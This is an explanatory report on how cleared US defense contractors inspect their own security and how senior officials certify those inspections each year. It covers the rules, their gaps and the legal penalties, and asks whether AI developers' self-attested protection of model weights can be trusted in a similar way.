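# Annual self-inspection and senior-official certification by cleared US defense contractors, and whether AI developers' security attestations can follow the model

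## Cleared contractors, model weights, and why both raise the question of self-certification

Companies that do classified work for the United States government must inspect their own security at least once a year. The most senior manager at each site then certifies to the government in writing that the inspection took place and that the company has corrected the problems it found. These requirements are part of the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), under which private companies, universities and laboratories may hold government secrets. The program relies on what organizations report about themselves. Nearly everything the public knows about the security of model weights, the files that make up the most capable artificial intelligence models, also comes from their owners' own accounts. Both cases raise the question of when a government, or anyone else, can rely on an organization's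 certified account of its own security.

### Why private companies hold government secrets

The government hires private firms to design and build much of what its armed forces use, and those firms need classified information to build secret devices. *Executive Order 12829* (National Archives, 1993), issued by President George H. W. Bush, set up the National Industrial Security Program to protect that information. It requires outsiders who get access to classified information through a contract, license or grant to protect it to a standard equivalent to the government's own.

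Michael Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the unit of the National Archives that monitors the program. According to ISOO's *Transcript for the NISPPAC Public Meeting on March 18, 2026* (2026), he opened the meeting with a 1940s example, the proximity fuse, which sets off a warhead near its target without a direct hit. Emerson Radio, better known for household radios, had a contract to make it. Julius Rosenberg, an inspector for the Army's Signal Corps, stole the technology and passed it to his Soviet handler. Thomas also credited the stolen fuse with the downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, but a speech is weak evidence for that link. The theft itself is more useful here, because an inspector took the secret from a contractor.

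Foreign interest in contractors continues. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is the Department of Defense body that oversees most companies in the program. In 2023 it reviewed thousands of incidents in which foreign entities had probably tried to get classified information or technology from industry, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Electronics, software and military communications together made up 36 percent of the suspicious contacts.

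### One program, one manual

Before 1993, several federal agencies ran their own industrial security programs, and a company with several government customers could face multiple sets of rules. Bush's order replaced them with one. The motive was partly economic. The order describes both leaks and redundant, overlapping requirements as obstacles to the national interest. It directed the Secretary of Defense to issue a single manual and, in setting each requirement, to weigh the damage a disclosure would do, the threat to the information, and the cost of protecting it.

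The result is the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM). It was a Department of Defense policy document until February 24, 2021, when it took effect as a federal regulation (32 CFR Part 117). Contractors had six months to comply. DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule* lists the main changes, including added responsibilities for the senior manager who signs the annual certificate. The government's right to inspect contractors predates the regulation. Under the 1993 order, inspectors may act on the terms of a contract, license or grant as well as on a regulation, so a company accepts inspection as a condition of the work.

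The current *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020) covers every executive agency and every industrial, educational or commercial body to which the government has granted access to classified information. It applies from the first bid to the end of the contract. It also covers firms whose staff have no need to know classified information but work where they could not avoid seeing or overhearing it.

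Officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the damage to national security that its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The levels are Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

### What a facility clearance allows, and what its loss costs

No company may access classified information until the government has granted it a facility clearance. The clearance is a finding that an organization, or one of its sites, is eligible for access up to a given level. Permission to store classified material is a separate decision that depends on whether the site can keep it safe. Many cleared companies therefore keep no classified material on their premises, and their employees do classified work at a government building or another contractor's plant. GAO refers to such sites by their official term,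 "non-possessing" facilities.

A company cannot apply for a clearance itself. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for specific work that requires access to classified information. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in business. Foreign owners may not have so much influence that access would be inconsistent with the national interest, and certain company officials must also qualify for access to classified information. The clearance lasts until the government ends it. The company may not use it in advertising, but benefits commercially from the contracts it makes possible.

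If a company stops meeting the requirements, DCSA can invalidate its clearance as an interim step. During the invalidation, the company cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the contracting agency agrees, and it has a chance to fix the problems. If the company cannot or will not protect classified information, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

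Revocation could put a firm that depends on classified defense work out of business. A large company that sells mainly to the public and has one small classified team would lose one source of revenue and some reputation. The rule makes no allowance for this difference, so a sanction meant to keep contractors honest is much harsher for some than for others.

### The overseers

The Department of Defense created DCSA in 2019 by merging three organizations that had handled industrial security, background investigations and clearance decisions. (Recent official papers, including a notice from DCSA (2026), call the parent department the Department of War.) Under the 1993 order, the Secretary of Defense inspects contractors on behalf of other agencies that sign agreements for this. Thirty-five have signed, from the Department of Agriculture to NASA, and DCSA inspects contractors for them as well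 as for the military. DCSA estimates that it covers 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts.

Four other bodies have oversight powers of their own, which the manual keeps for particular kinds of secret:

- The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control access to information classified under the Atomic Energy Act.
- The Director of National Intelligence controls access to information about intelligence sources and methods.
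- The Department of Homeland Security runs a program for sharing classified information with operators of critical infrastructure.

Each may inspect contractors itself. In the great majority of cases, though, the official who reads a contractor's annual certificate works for DCSA.

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems, according to GAO, which drew on a DCSA overview from November 2024. In March 2026, DCSA official William Vaughn told the program's advisory committee that contractors had about 4,550 active classified systems, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). He attributed the drop to a purge of duplicate entries from the agency's records. The earlier count was therefore too high, which raises some doubt about how well the agency knew its own inventory.

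### The people whom the government knows by name

A clearance belongs to an organization, but DCSA also keeps a list of the individuals who could misdirect that organization, called key management personnel (KMP). The list includes anyone with a majority interest in the company and any official with direct or indirect authority to influence its management or its classified work. Some of these people must obtain a personal clearance. DCSA can let others go without one if the company's governing board passes a formal resolution excluding them from classified information and sends the agency a copy.

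Every cleared facility must fill three posts on that list, generally with US citizens. The senior management official (SMO) has ultimate authority over the facility and signs the annual certification. The facility security officer (FSO) supervises the security program day to day and is the person most employees deal with about security. The insider threat program senior official (ITPSO) runs the program to identify employees who might misuse their access. All three need personal clearances at the same level as the facility's.

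Under the eCFR text, one employee may hold more than one of these posts, depending on the size and complexity of the company's security operations. This is sensible for a firm of a dozen people, but it means that the person who runs the security program there may also inspect it and certify to the government that its faults have been fixed.

### Secrets the program does not cover

The NISPOM requires cleared contractors to protect classified information, which the government has determined needs protection in the interest of national security, but not their own company secrets. A contractor could lose the plans for its most valuable commercial product to a foreign competitor without violating the manual, as long as nothing classified was lost with them.

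Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that law or policy still requires agencies to control. Compliance with the CUI rules falls outside the NISP, although inspectors may look at it during the same visit. Company secrets are not CUI either, because the definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor arose from work for one.

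An AI company's most valuable secret, the weights of its models, usually falls into this gap. Weights are the numbers that make up a modern AI model, stored as a very large file. During training, the developer's computers adjust them repeatedly until the model performs well, so the file contains the results of all that computing, data and research. Anyone who copies it and has suitable hardware can run the model without paying for its training, and can retrain it to remove the refusals that the developer built in. The developer can neither watch how a thief uses the copy nor take it back. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights would gain the model's abilities, including dangerous ones, all at once.

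Most public statements about how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, protect their weights come from the developers themselves. Taking on defense work does not by itself subject that protection to outside review under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). A developer could hold a facility clearance and pass every government review, yet have no duty under the program's manual to guard its commercial weights unless the government classified them or they came to contain classified information.

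### Inspect, certify, be checked

The weakest form of assurance is a self-attestation, an organization's own statement, unchecked by outsiders, that it meets a standard. The strongest is an outside assessment, in which a government inspector or an independent assessor tests the same claims. The contractor scheme combines the two. A contractor must inspect its own program at least annually, write a formal report and keep it available to the government. The SMO must certify the result. DCSA also conducts its own security reviews, at intervals it sets and sometimes unannounced, and a contractor that refuses to take part cannot keep its clearance.

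There is a good case for starting with the company's own inspection, because employees know where the classified material is, which procedures people skip and who has been behaving oddly. A visiting official will not learn as much in a few days, and DCSA could not continuously inspect more than 12,500 facilities even with a far larger staff. But the people who know most about a weakness often have the most to lose by reporting it. A certificate is useful only if the signer has reason to find out the truth and reason to fear being caught in a falsehood. That fear depends heavily on government inspections, and DCSA carries out less than 40 percent of the required ones, according to GAO.

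The program is moving toward more reliance on contractors' judgment. According to ISOO, companies have been able since January 2026 to approve their own open storage areas, rooms where classified material may stay outside locked containers, if they follow DCSA's procedures. Industry representatives are also pressing for a broader overhaul they call "NISP 2.0". At the March meeting, one of their working groups promised recommendations within about four months, and the Defense Department's representative welcomed the effort.

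## How a contractor inspects itself

The regulation devotes only a few lines to the yearly self-inspection. Paragraph (h)(2)(i) of eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the government's online copy of that part of the manual, sets out what the inspection must cover, and paragraph (h)(2)(ii) requires a written report. Contractors must also review their security programs on a continuing basis. The manual applies at each cleared location, so a company with six cleared sites has six programs to inspect.

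### What the inspection must cover

The regulation lists five subjects and does not define them. In ordinary terms they are:

- classified activity, meaning the work that employees do with secrets, including meetings and visits;
- classified information, meaning the documents, drawings and hardware themselves;
- classified information systems, the computers and networks that process secrets;
- the conditions of the overall security program, such as training, clearance records and reporting;
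- the insider threat program.

The subjects overlap. For example, a badly marked drawing on a classified computer falls under at least two of them. The overall program is by far the broadest, covering matters as different as whether new employees get a security briefing and whether the company has told the government about a foreign investor.

Every self-inspection must also have "sufficient scope, depth, and frequency", and management must support it during the inspection and while the company fixes any problems it finds. The regulation does not define "sufficient" or set a minimum number of interviews or hours. It also does not require the inspector to have particular qualifications or to be independent of the people under inspection.

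The wording is vague because the same sentence has to fit a shipyard with thousands of cleared workers and a consultancy with five. But the vagueness leaves the company to judge whether its own inspection was good enough. A DCSA official who later finds the inspection perfunctory can cite the phrase against the company but has no numerical standard to apply.

### Sampling classification decisions

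The regulation is a little more specific about derivative classification. The self-inspection must include a review of representative samples of the contractor's derivative classification actions, if it has any.

Only government officials with special authority can make the initial decision to classify information. Contractors' employees do derivative classification, which means restating or combining information the government has already classified and marking the new document as its sources or the government's classification guide require. For example, an engineer who copies the range of a secret radar from a government specification onto a slide has classified that slide derivatively. Photocopying the specification doesn't count as derivative classification, because the copy contains nothing new.

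Marking mistakes can do harm for years. If the engineer leaves the marking off, colleagues will treat the slide as an ordinary document and may email it or leave it on a desk. Agencies check their own decisions in a similar way. eCFR's *Subpart F—Self-Inspections* requires each agency to regularly review representative samples of its original and derivative classification actions.

The contractor rule does not set a sample size, which affects how likely an inspection is to find errors. If a share *p* of a large collection of documents is wrongly marked and an inspector picks *n* documents at random, the chance of catching at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one document in twenty is wrongly marked, a sample of ten has about a 40 percent chance of including one, and the inspector would need 59 documents to reach 95 percent. A company can therefore review a sample and truthfully report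 that it found no errors when the collection still contains some.

### The handbook

Most of the practical detail comes from DCSA's *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2021). The latest edition in circulation is the second version of June 2021. In summer 2022 an industry working group was updating it to include more automation, according to NISPPAC (2022), the newsletter of industry's members on the program's advisory committee. The handbook has no legal force, and DCSA describes its checklists as a starting point that each company should adapt.

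It contains 234 questions in 26 checklists, each tied to a section of the regulation. The company first ticks which of 18 statements describe its business, such as that it has classified information systems or that its employees travel overseas. Some of these answers determine which checklists apply.

| Group of checklists | Which facilities use it | Checklists | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | All cleared facilities | 8 | 88 |
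| Safeguarding | Those with a contractual requirement to safeguard classified material | 13 | 74 |
| Special | Those with classified subcontracts, classified computer systems, international work, nuclear weapon design information or communications security material | 5 | 72 |

The company answers each question yes, no or not applicable, with a space for notes on how it meets the requirement. A second person could verify some of the answers, such as whether the people who monitor the alarms hold Secret clearances or whether staff analyze the audit records of classified computers every week. Other questions call for judgment, such as whether the company keeps classified visits to a minimum. At the end of each checklist, the company also grades the design and the results of its program on separate five-point scales, where the top grade is "Superb benchmark program". The regulation does not require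 these grades.

DCSA divides the work into three stages. Before the inspection, the FSO collects the results of the last government review, the contract forms that specify what is classified, the classification guides, and employees' clearance records. The FSO also reviews the company's press releases and website, presumably because public announcements can reveal classified information. The FSO then sets a date, asks senior managers for support, and announces the inspection to the staff.

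Employees who know the date of an inspection can tidy up beforehand, so the inspector may see the office at its best. DCSA can arrive unannounced for its own reviews, but the handbook doesn't suggest that companies inspect themselves without notice. It advises them to explain the process to employees and put them at ease, which probably makes interviews franker but gives up surprise.

The contractor checks its documents, equipment and people against the checklists. DCSA urges the FSO to talk to employees where they work and to ask open rather than leading questions. Suggested interviewees include the receptionist, mail room staff, and people in sales and human resources. Cleared employees should also demonstrate what they do, for instance by preparing a classified package for shipment in front of the inspector, because a person who can recite a procedure may still skip steps.

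The handbook supplies separate questions for cleared and uncleared employees. Cleared employees are asked about their last security briefing, who else can open their safes, and what they would do after committing a violation themselves. The questions for uncleared employees include "Have you ever heard classified information being discussed?" and "If you found unprotected classified information what would you do?" These are among the handbook's most useful questions, because an uncleared employee who has overheard classified information can reveal a failure that no file would show, and did not help run the program that failed.

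### Findings, remedies and the formal report

After the inspection, the company must fix the problems it found. In the electronic version of the handbook, the FSO can press a button that turns every "no" answer into an entry in a log of findings. Each entry has fields for the problem, its status and its resolution.

If the company fixes a problem, changes the answer from "no" to "yes" and refreshes the log, the program deletes the entry unless someone has first set its status to "closed". DCSA warns users about this in the instructions, but a user can still easily erase the best evidence that the self-inspection worked, either by accident or to get a clean record.

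Under paragraph (h)(2)(ii), the contractor must then prepare a formal report that describes the self-inspection, its findings and how the company resolved them. The company does not have to send the report to the government, but must keep it for DCSA to read until DCSA has completed its next security review. The SMO separately sends DCSA the annual certification.

DCSA receives the certificate every year but may not see the self-inspection report behind it until its next security review. If that review comes after four years, officials should find four reports and can check whether the same fault appears in each. The rule no longer requires the company to keep the reports once the review is over, so a problem that recurs every five or six years could look new each time.

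### What "annually" means

In its December 2025 newsletter, DCSA interpreted the annual requirement as one self-inspection per calendar year. Classified computer systems have a stricter schedule of one self-inspection every 12 months. A newly cleared facility must conduct its first self-inspection within 12 months.

The calendar-year reading allows gaps of almost two years between inspections. A company that inspects itself on January 1, 2026 and again on December 31, 2027 has done so once in each year, with 729 days in between. Few companies would plan a gap that long, but one could easily inspect itself in March of one year and November of the next, 20 months apart.

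The regulation also limits this by requiring contractors to inspect themselves "at intervals consistent with risk management principles" and often enough for the inspections to be sufficient. A company with a lot of classified information and high staff turnover would find it hard to justify a gap of nearly two years under either requirement, though a small company with little classified work could probably justify one.

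The phrase about risk management is much older than the yearly minimum. It was the standard in the *Self Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2006) from DSS Academy, the training arm of the Defense Security Service, a predecessor of DCSA. Contractors then had to inspect themselves, but how often depended on the risk as they and their government inspectors judged it. The wording remained in the *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2008) and the *Self-Inspection Handbook for NISP Contractors* (2013).

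Conforming Change 2 to DoD's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2006), dated May 18, 2016, made self-inspection a yearly duty by requiring a senior manager to certify every year that one had taken place. A blog post for security officers, *NISPOM Change 2 Guidance and Self-Inspections For NISP Contractors* (2016), quotes the new text, which also required contractors to sample derivative classification decisions and retain a formal report. An annotated edition of the manual marks one earlier amendment, Conforming Change 1 of March 26, 2013, but that amendment cannot have introduced the yearly duty because the handbook with the old wording appeared after it, in November 2013.

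Change 2 required a manager to certify a self-inspection every year, which in practice made the inspection annual too. The present regulation explicitly requires the inspection itself "at least annually," so a manager cannot certify the same inspection twice.

### An invented company

Alder Street Optics, an invented company, designs lenses for a military night sight. Nine of its 22 employees hold Secret clearances. The company keeps classified drawings in a safe and has one classified computer, which is not connected to anything else. The president is the SMO. The office manager is both FSO and head of the insider threat program. An engineer is the information system security manager, a post the regulation requires at any contractor that processes classified information on its own computers.

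DCSA cleared the company on March 2, 2026, so its first self-inspection is due within the following 12 months. The office manager schedules it for January 2027. She ticks the handbook's statements about safeguarding and classified systems and gets 182 questions, of which 88 are basic, 74 cover safeguarding and 20 cover information systems. Many do not apply to the company. It has no intrusion alarm, for example, so she can dismiss most of the 14 questions in the alarm checklist.

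She reads the contract papers and the classification guide, tells the president what she needs, and emails the staff the inspection date. Over three days she interviews the nine cleared employees and the receptionist, watches two engineers take drawings out of the safe and put them back, and reviews the computer's records with the engineer who manages it. She picks ten drawings at random from the 40 classified ones the company has produced since it received its clearance.

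By the end she has four findings:

1. Two of the ten drawings do not identify the person who classified them.
2. The receptionist does not know whom to tell if she finds a classified paper.
3. Nobody analyzed the classified computer's audit records for five weeks in the autumn, while the engineer was on leave.
4. An engineer who knew the combination of the safe left the company in October, and nobody has changed it since.

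The remedies for the first three are simple. Because two of the ten drawings sampled were faulty, the office manager checks the other 30 and finds three more. The classifiers correct all five. The office manager briefs the receptionist, and the president appoints a deputy to analyze the audit records when the engineer is away. If only four of the 40 drawings had been faulty, a random sample of ten would have missed all four about 30 percent of the time, and the company would have had no reason to check the rest.

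The safe is the more serious problem, because someone without a right to the drawings could have opened it at any time for three months. The office manager has the combination changed, compares the contents with the company's records, and checks whether the former employee came back to the building. She finds nothing missing and no sign of a visit. If she had found a likely loss, separate rules would have required the company to report it to DCSA without waiting for the annual report.

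She then writes a three-page report listing the findings and what the company did about each. She briefs the president and files the report for DCSA's next review. Under the calendar-year reading, the next general self-inspection could wait until December 31, 2028, almost two years later. But the classified computer needs one by January 2028, so it would be sensible to do both inspections then.

The office manager was herself responsible for changing the combination. She could have changed it quietly in January, answered "yes" to the question about combination changes, and written a report with three findings. The president would have had no way to tell. An alert DCSA official might later have noticed the delay by comparing the date of the change with the date the engineer left, if both records still existed.

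### The inspector is usually the person who runs the program

Larger companies have more people to choose from, but the arrangement is usually the same. DCSA addresses its handbook to the FSO, whose job in the inspection is to verify and validate that the facility's program complies with the manual. The 2006 edition described this task in the same words. The government's training center for security staff launched a 90-minute online course on self-inspection, primarily for FSOs (CDSE, 2011).

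Some of the checklist questions put the FSO in an odd position because they concern the FSO's own conduct or that of the FSO's boss. In one, the FSO must state whether "you, as the FSO" have completed the required training within six months of appointment. In the checklist on procedures, five of the 13 questions concern the SMO, who appoints the FSO. They include whether the SMO is fully informed about the facility's classified work and bases decisions on a thorough knowledge of the threat. An FSO who answers "no" is stating, in a report that DCSA may read, that the boss is not doing the job. FSOs will probably give few such answers, even when they would be accurate.

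A note on the handbook's findings page refers to "certification by FSO", although the regulation requires a senior manager to certify, as does the handbook elsewhere.

The regulation does not prevent contractors from using more independent inspectors. A company with several sites could have its security officers inspect one another's facilities, and a small company could hire a cleared consultant for a few days. In both cases the inspector would not have built the program and would have less to lose from a bad result. The cost would fall hardest on the smallest firms.

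Employees can bypass the company's inspector by calling hotlines run by federal agencies, where they can report security irregularities without fear of reprisal. Companies must tell their employees about these hotlines. A receptionist who had reported an unlocked safe could call one if the self-inspection found nothing, but she might not know what it found, because the regulation does not require the company to show its report to the staff.

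## What the senior management official signs

The company keeps the self-inspection report in its own files, but every year the senior management official (SMO) sends the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) a short written certificate. The facility security officer (FSO) usually carries out the inspection, and the SMO relies on the FSO's account of it. The certificate's value therefore depends heavily on its exact wording and on the penalties for signing a false one.

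### The executive who signs

The senior management official is typically the chief executive or majority owner, according to *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, a briefing for contractors by the law firm Blank Rome. Under DCSA's guidance sheet *Senior Management Official*, officials read the company's governance documents and board minutes to confirm that the person has enough authority, so a company can't simply pick a junior manager.

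The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* section gives the SMO five duties:

- ensure that the company maintains security controls that meet the regulation;
- appoint the FSO and the head of the insider threat program in writing;
- remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations;
- base decisions on classified threat reports and a thorough understanding of the harm that a loss of secrets could do;
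- keep accountability for the facility's management and operations, without delegating it to a subordinate manager.

Until 2021, according to the law firm Blank Rome, an SMO could delegate responsibility for the security program to another employee. The regulation now plainly prohibits this. In the preamble to the 2020 rule, the Department of Defense wrote that it had clarified the SMO's duties to reflect the "critical role and accountability of this position". Blank Rome also says DCSA is signaling that it will hold SMOs accountable if they fall short, though law firms have some reason to stress this risk because they earn fees from worried contractors.

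The SMO may still leave the daily work to others. The SMO does not have to work at the site, as long as he or she knows what classified work goes on there and can carry out the duties above.

A company with several cleared sites can have the home office's senior management official (SMO) serve as SMO for every branch, or it can appoint a separate SMO at a branch, who then certifies that branch's self-inspection. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) says the home office SMO remains ultimately accountable either way. But when a branch has its own SMO, DCSA does not require anyone to brief the home office SMO on the results of the branch's inspection. It only encourages branches to pass on weaknesses that could harm classified work. The home office SMO may therefore never hear about a bad branch inspection, even if everyone follows the rules.

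### The four statements

Paragraph (h)(2)(iii) of the regulation requires the SMO to certify to the government, in writing and every year, that:

1. the company has conducted a self-inspection;
2. someone has briefed the other key management personnel (KMP) on the results;
3. the company has taken appropriate corrective actions;
4. management fully supports the security program at the facility "in the manner as described in the certification".

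The statement that an inspection took place is the easiest to check, since a company that conducted one should have a report to show for it. The regulation separately requires inspections to have sufficient scope and depth, but the SMO certifies only that one occurred. DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service (DSS), required slightly more when certification began. Under its *ISL 2016-02* (2016), a guidance letter to industry, the SMO had to certify an inspection "in accordance with the provisions" of the manual's paragraph on self-inspections, which included the requirement for sufficient scope and depth. An SMO who certified a ten-minute inspection under that wording would have been making a false statement, but could argue that the same certification is true under the present wording because an inspection did take place.

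The required briefing informs people besides the senior management official, so a director who has heard about an unlocked safe can't later claim ignorance. DCSA applies the requirement to everyone on the facility's list of key management personnel except those the company has formally excluded from classified information. An excluded majority owner, who may control the budget, therefore need not be told what the inspection found.

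The briefing means little in a very small firm. At Alder Street Optics, the invented lens maker, the office manager holds both of the other security posts. If the president owns the company and no other officer influences its classified work, the office manager is the only other person on the list. She conducted the inspection and wrote the report, so the president would be certifying that she had been briefed on her own findings. The SMO does not certify in any of the four statements that he has read the report, although an SMO who hadn't would struggle to show that he had remained fully informed.

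The statement about corrective actions matters most in practice, because it covers what the company did about its faults. But the company decides what counts as "appropriate", and the wording is in the past tense, with no provision for unfinished repairs. Suppose an inspector finds in November that a storage room needs a new wall, and the builders can't come until March. The SMO could wait for the wall and miss the year's certification, or move the documents to a safe, call that appropriate, and sign. The second option is reasonable if the safe is good enough, but DCSA would not learn from the certificate that the room was still defective.

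The promise of full support is the vaguest, and it probably matters most as a promise about money, since the SMO can usually approve or refuse what the FSO asks for. According to the preamble to the 2020 rule, the largest facilities with permission to store classified material spent about $4.8 million each on security in 2017. Excluding those sites, businesses that did not qualify as small spent an average of $432,312. But the regulation does not link "fully supports" to any level of spending or staffing. The phrase "in the manner as described in the certification" suggests that the SMO should describe the support, in which case the promise covers only what the SMO describes.

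### What the SMO does not certify

The SMO does not certify that the facility complies with the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM) or that its classified information is safe, and does not have to state how many faults the inspector found or how serious they were. A facility with one mismarked drawing can therefore send DCSA the same four statements as one that left a safe open for three months.

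The program does ask for a statement of conformity when a contractor seeks approval for a classified computer system. The contractor submits a security plan with DCSA's *Risk Management Framework (RMF) Security Plan Submission and Certification Statement* (2020), in which the person submitting it formally certifies that the plan's requirements and procedures are in accordance with the NISPOM. This commits the signer to more than the annual certificate does, but it covers only one system, and DCSA can read the plan for itself.

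There are two good reasons not to demand a yearly statement of full compliance. First, a large facility will nearly always have some breach, so an honest SMO could rarely sign. Executives would either refuse or get used to signing something everybody knew was untrue. Second, each cleared company has already promised to comply by signing DD Form 441, an agreement with DCSA to follow the NISPOM and accept inspections. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The annual certificate adds evidence that the company has been looking for its own breaches.

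A certificate can therefore be accurate even when the report behind it is dishonest. If the office manager at Alder Street had left her most serious finding, the unchanged safe combination, out of her report, the president could still have truthfully signed every statement in the certificate sent to DCSA. An inspection had taken place, they both knew the reported results, the company had corrected the reported faults, and he supported the program.

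### The older letter

The Defense Security Service (DSS) once used a different text. Its *Self-Inspection Certification* is a template letter in which the SMO certified that the answers in an attached self-inspection checklist were "true and correct to the best of my knowledge". The template is undated, but DSS almost certainly wrote it before May 2016, because it cites the manual's paragraph on self-inspections as 1-206b. The Department of Defense's *Summary of Changes to DoDM 5220.22* shows that the second set of amendments to the manual renumbered that paragraph 1-207b that month. The same amendments introduced the four statements, in nearly their present form.

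| | Older DSS letter | Manual from May 2016 | Current regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Senior management official | "A senior management official" | "The SMO" |
| Inspection | Completed, with dates and names of inspectors | Conducted | Conducted |
| Findings | Checklist attached and certified as true | Report kept by the company for government review | Report kept by the company for government review |
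| Briefing | Not mentioned | Senior management | Other KMP |
| Corrective action | Not mentioned | Appropriate action taken | Appropriate actions taken |
| Management support | Not mentioned | Full support | Full support, "in the manner as described in the certification" |
| Warning about criminal penalties | Included | Not in the required text | Not in the required text |

An SMO who signed the older letter did not certify compliance either, because a checklist full of "no" answers could be true, but the signature did cover specific facts. If the office manager at Alder Street had answered "yes" to a question about changing combinations, the government would have had a specific false answer in a document the president had signed. The letter also stated who had inspected the facility, so DSS could see whether the FSO had inspected his or her own work.

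The Defense Department listed the new wording in 2016 without explaining it. Before the certificate became compulsory that year, contractors could earn credit toward a better security rating by sending DSS their self-inspection results before its annual visit, according to DSS's guide to its ratings (2016). The template letter, with its checklist, would have suited that purpose, though DSS may have had other uses for it. DSS dropped the credit after the amendments because every contractor now had to write a report and certify annually.

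The government thus gave up detailed results from some contractors in exchange for a brief statement from all of them, about 12,800 facilities at the time. There were plausible reasons to leave the reports with the companies. Reading that many checklists would have been a great deal of work for DSS, and a central collection would have shown any foreign intelligence service that obtained it where contractors were weak. But DSS also lost the chance to see faults early.

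After the change, DSS instead gave credit for inspections that were more independent, such as a review by another of the company's facilities or by an outside cleared contractor. A company earned no credit for completing and certifying the one required self-inspection.

### Recording the certificate

Contractors have filed the certificate online since January 2017. DSS (2016) told them in its December newsletter to use the Electronic Facility Clearance System, which the National Industrial Security System (NISS) later replaced. Online filing has made it less clear who is making the statement.

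DCSA's guidance is that only the designated SMO may certify the self-inspection. But under DCSA's user guide for the website, *NISS Overview* (2020), "security staff" complete and submit the annual form. That group includes the FSO and the FSO's assistant. It also formally includes KMP, but according to the guide their functions in the system are limited. The company must write its report and brief senior management before anyone submits the form.

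The two documents are compatible if the SMO makes the certification and the FSO enters it. A careful company would have the SMO sign a dated copy of the four statements and keep it with the report. If the FSO fills in the form after a brief conversation, it is harder to prove later what the SMO knew or agreed to, which matters because the laws against false certification depend largely on the signer's state of mind.

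### Prosecution for a false statement

Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to lie to the federal government on a matter within its jurisdiction, whether or not the statement is under oath. The older DSS letter quoted the statute as a warning, but the statute applies even if a form does not mention it. The maximum prison sentence is ordinarily five years.

Prosecutors must prove that the statement was false, that the person made it knowingly and willfully, and that it was material, meaning it could influence an official decision. An SMO who certified an inspection that never took place would be an obvious target for prosecution. Materiality should not be hard to show, because DCSA could rely on the certificate in deciding which facilities to visit first.

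The other three statements are harder to prosecute. A jury would have to find that the SMO knew an action was not "appropriate", or knew that management's support was less than full. An SMO who honestly believed a dishonest FSO would have a defense. The FSO might not have that defense, because federal law also punishes anyone who willfully causes someone else to commit the forbidden act.

### How the False Claims Act works

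The False Claims Act lets the government recover money through a civil suit. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and generally keep 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. The facility security officer (FSO), the person best placed to expose a false certificate, therefore has a financial reason to do so.

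The certificate does not request payment, and it goes to DCSA rather than to the office that pays the contractor. But the False Claims Act also covers false records and statements that are material to a false claim. A plaintiff would argue that the certificate helped the company get its invoices for classified work paid.

To prove falsity, the plaintiff could show that a certified statement was untrue, or argue that the company, by billing for classified work, implied that it was meeting the security rules in its contract. The Supreme Court accepted a version of the second theory in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), where a clinic had billed a public health program for treatment by unqualified staff. The Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if its specific representations about the service are misleading half-truths because it leaves out a breach.

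The act covers people who know that a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out, or recklessly disregard the truth. It does not require proof of intent to defraud. This standard is lower than the criminal statute's, and an executive who signs without asking any questions could be liable under it. The SMO's duty to remain fully informed would make that conduct look worse.

The false statement must be material, meaning that it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of influencing it. The Supreme Court called this standard demanding in *Escobar*. If the government regularly pays in full despite knowing about a particular kind of breach, that is strong evidence that the breach is not material.

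Materiality is probably the biggest obstacle to a suit over a self-inspection certificate. The contractor's lawyers would argue that a missing self-inspection doesn't matter to payment, since an agency may let a company continue existing contracts even after DCSA has invalidated its clearance. The plaintiff would answer that a company without a clearance cannot do classified work, and that the clearance depends on following the manual. That answer is much stronger against a company that made up five years of inspections than against one that exaggerated management's support.

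The loss is also hard to measure. If Alder Street delivered good lenses but falsely certified an inspection, the Army still received what it ordered, so the government would have to persuade a court that the lenses were worth less because the company was less secure.

The Justice Department has used the act in cases about clearances. In 2015 Netcracker Technology agreed to pay $11.4 million, and Computer Sciences Corporation $1.35 million, to settle allegations that they had used people without the required security clearances on a Defense Department contract. The same year US Investigations Services, which carried out background checks for clearances, gave up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it, to settle allegations that it had delivered investigations as complete without performing the quality reviews its contract required. Neither settlement included a finding of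 liability or concerned an SMO's certificate.

The background-check case is the closer parallel because the company there also allegedly misrepresented an internal check. But in both cases the government could point to bills for the deficient work, such as labor by uncleared employees or investigations that nobody had reviewed. The annual certificate is not tied to any particular bill. Settlements over contractors' cybersecurity also rested on requirements that were part of the contracted work.

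### Losing the clearance

DCSA has a quicker sanction than a lawsuit. The manual requires the annual certificate, so a false one is a breach, and DCSA can respond by invalidating the facility clearance or, in a serious case, revoking it. The agency would not have to prove a financial loss.

Other contractors would notice a change in a facility's clearance, because they use NISS to verify it before sending classified material there and can ask for automatic notice. NISS still returns a result for an invalidated facility but not for a revoked one, so other contractors can no longer verify a revoked facility as a lawful recipient. Under the 2016 rating system, DSS also told a facility's government customers about any marginal or unsatisfactory rating, and they could suspend work. DSS described such ratings as rare and reassessed the facility within 60 to 120 days.

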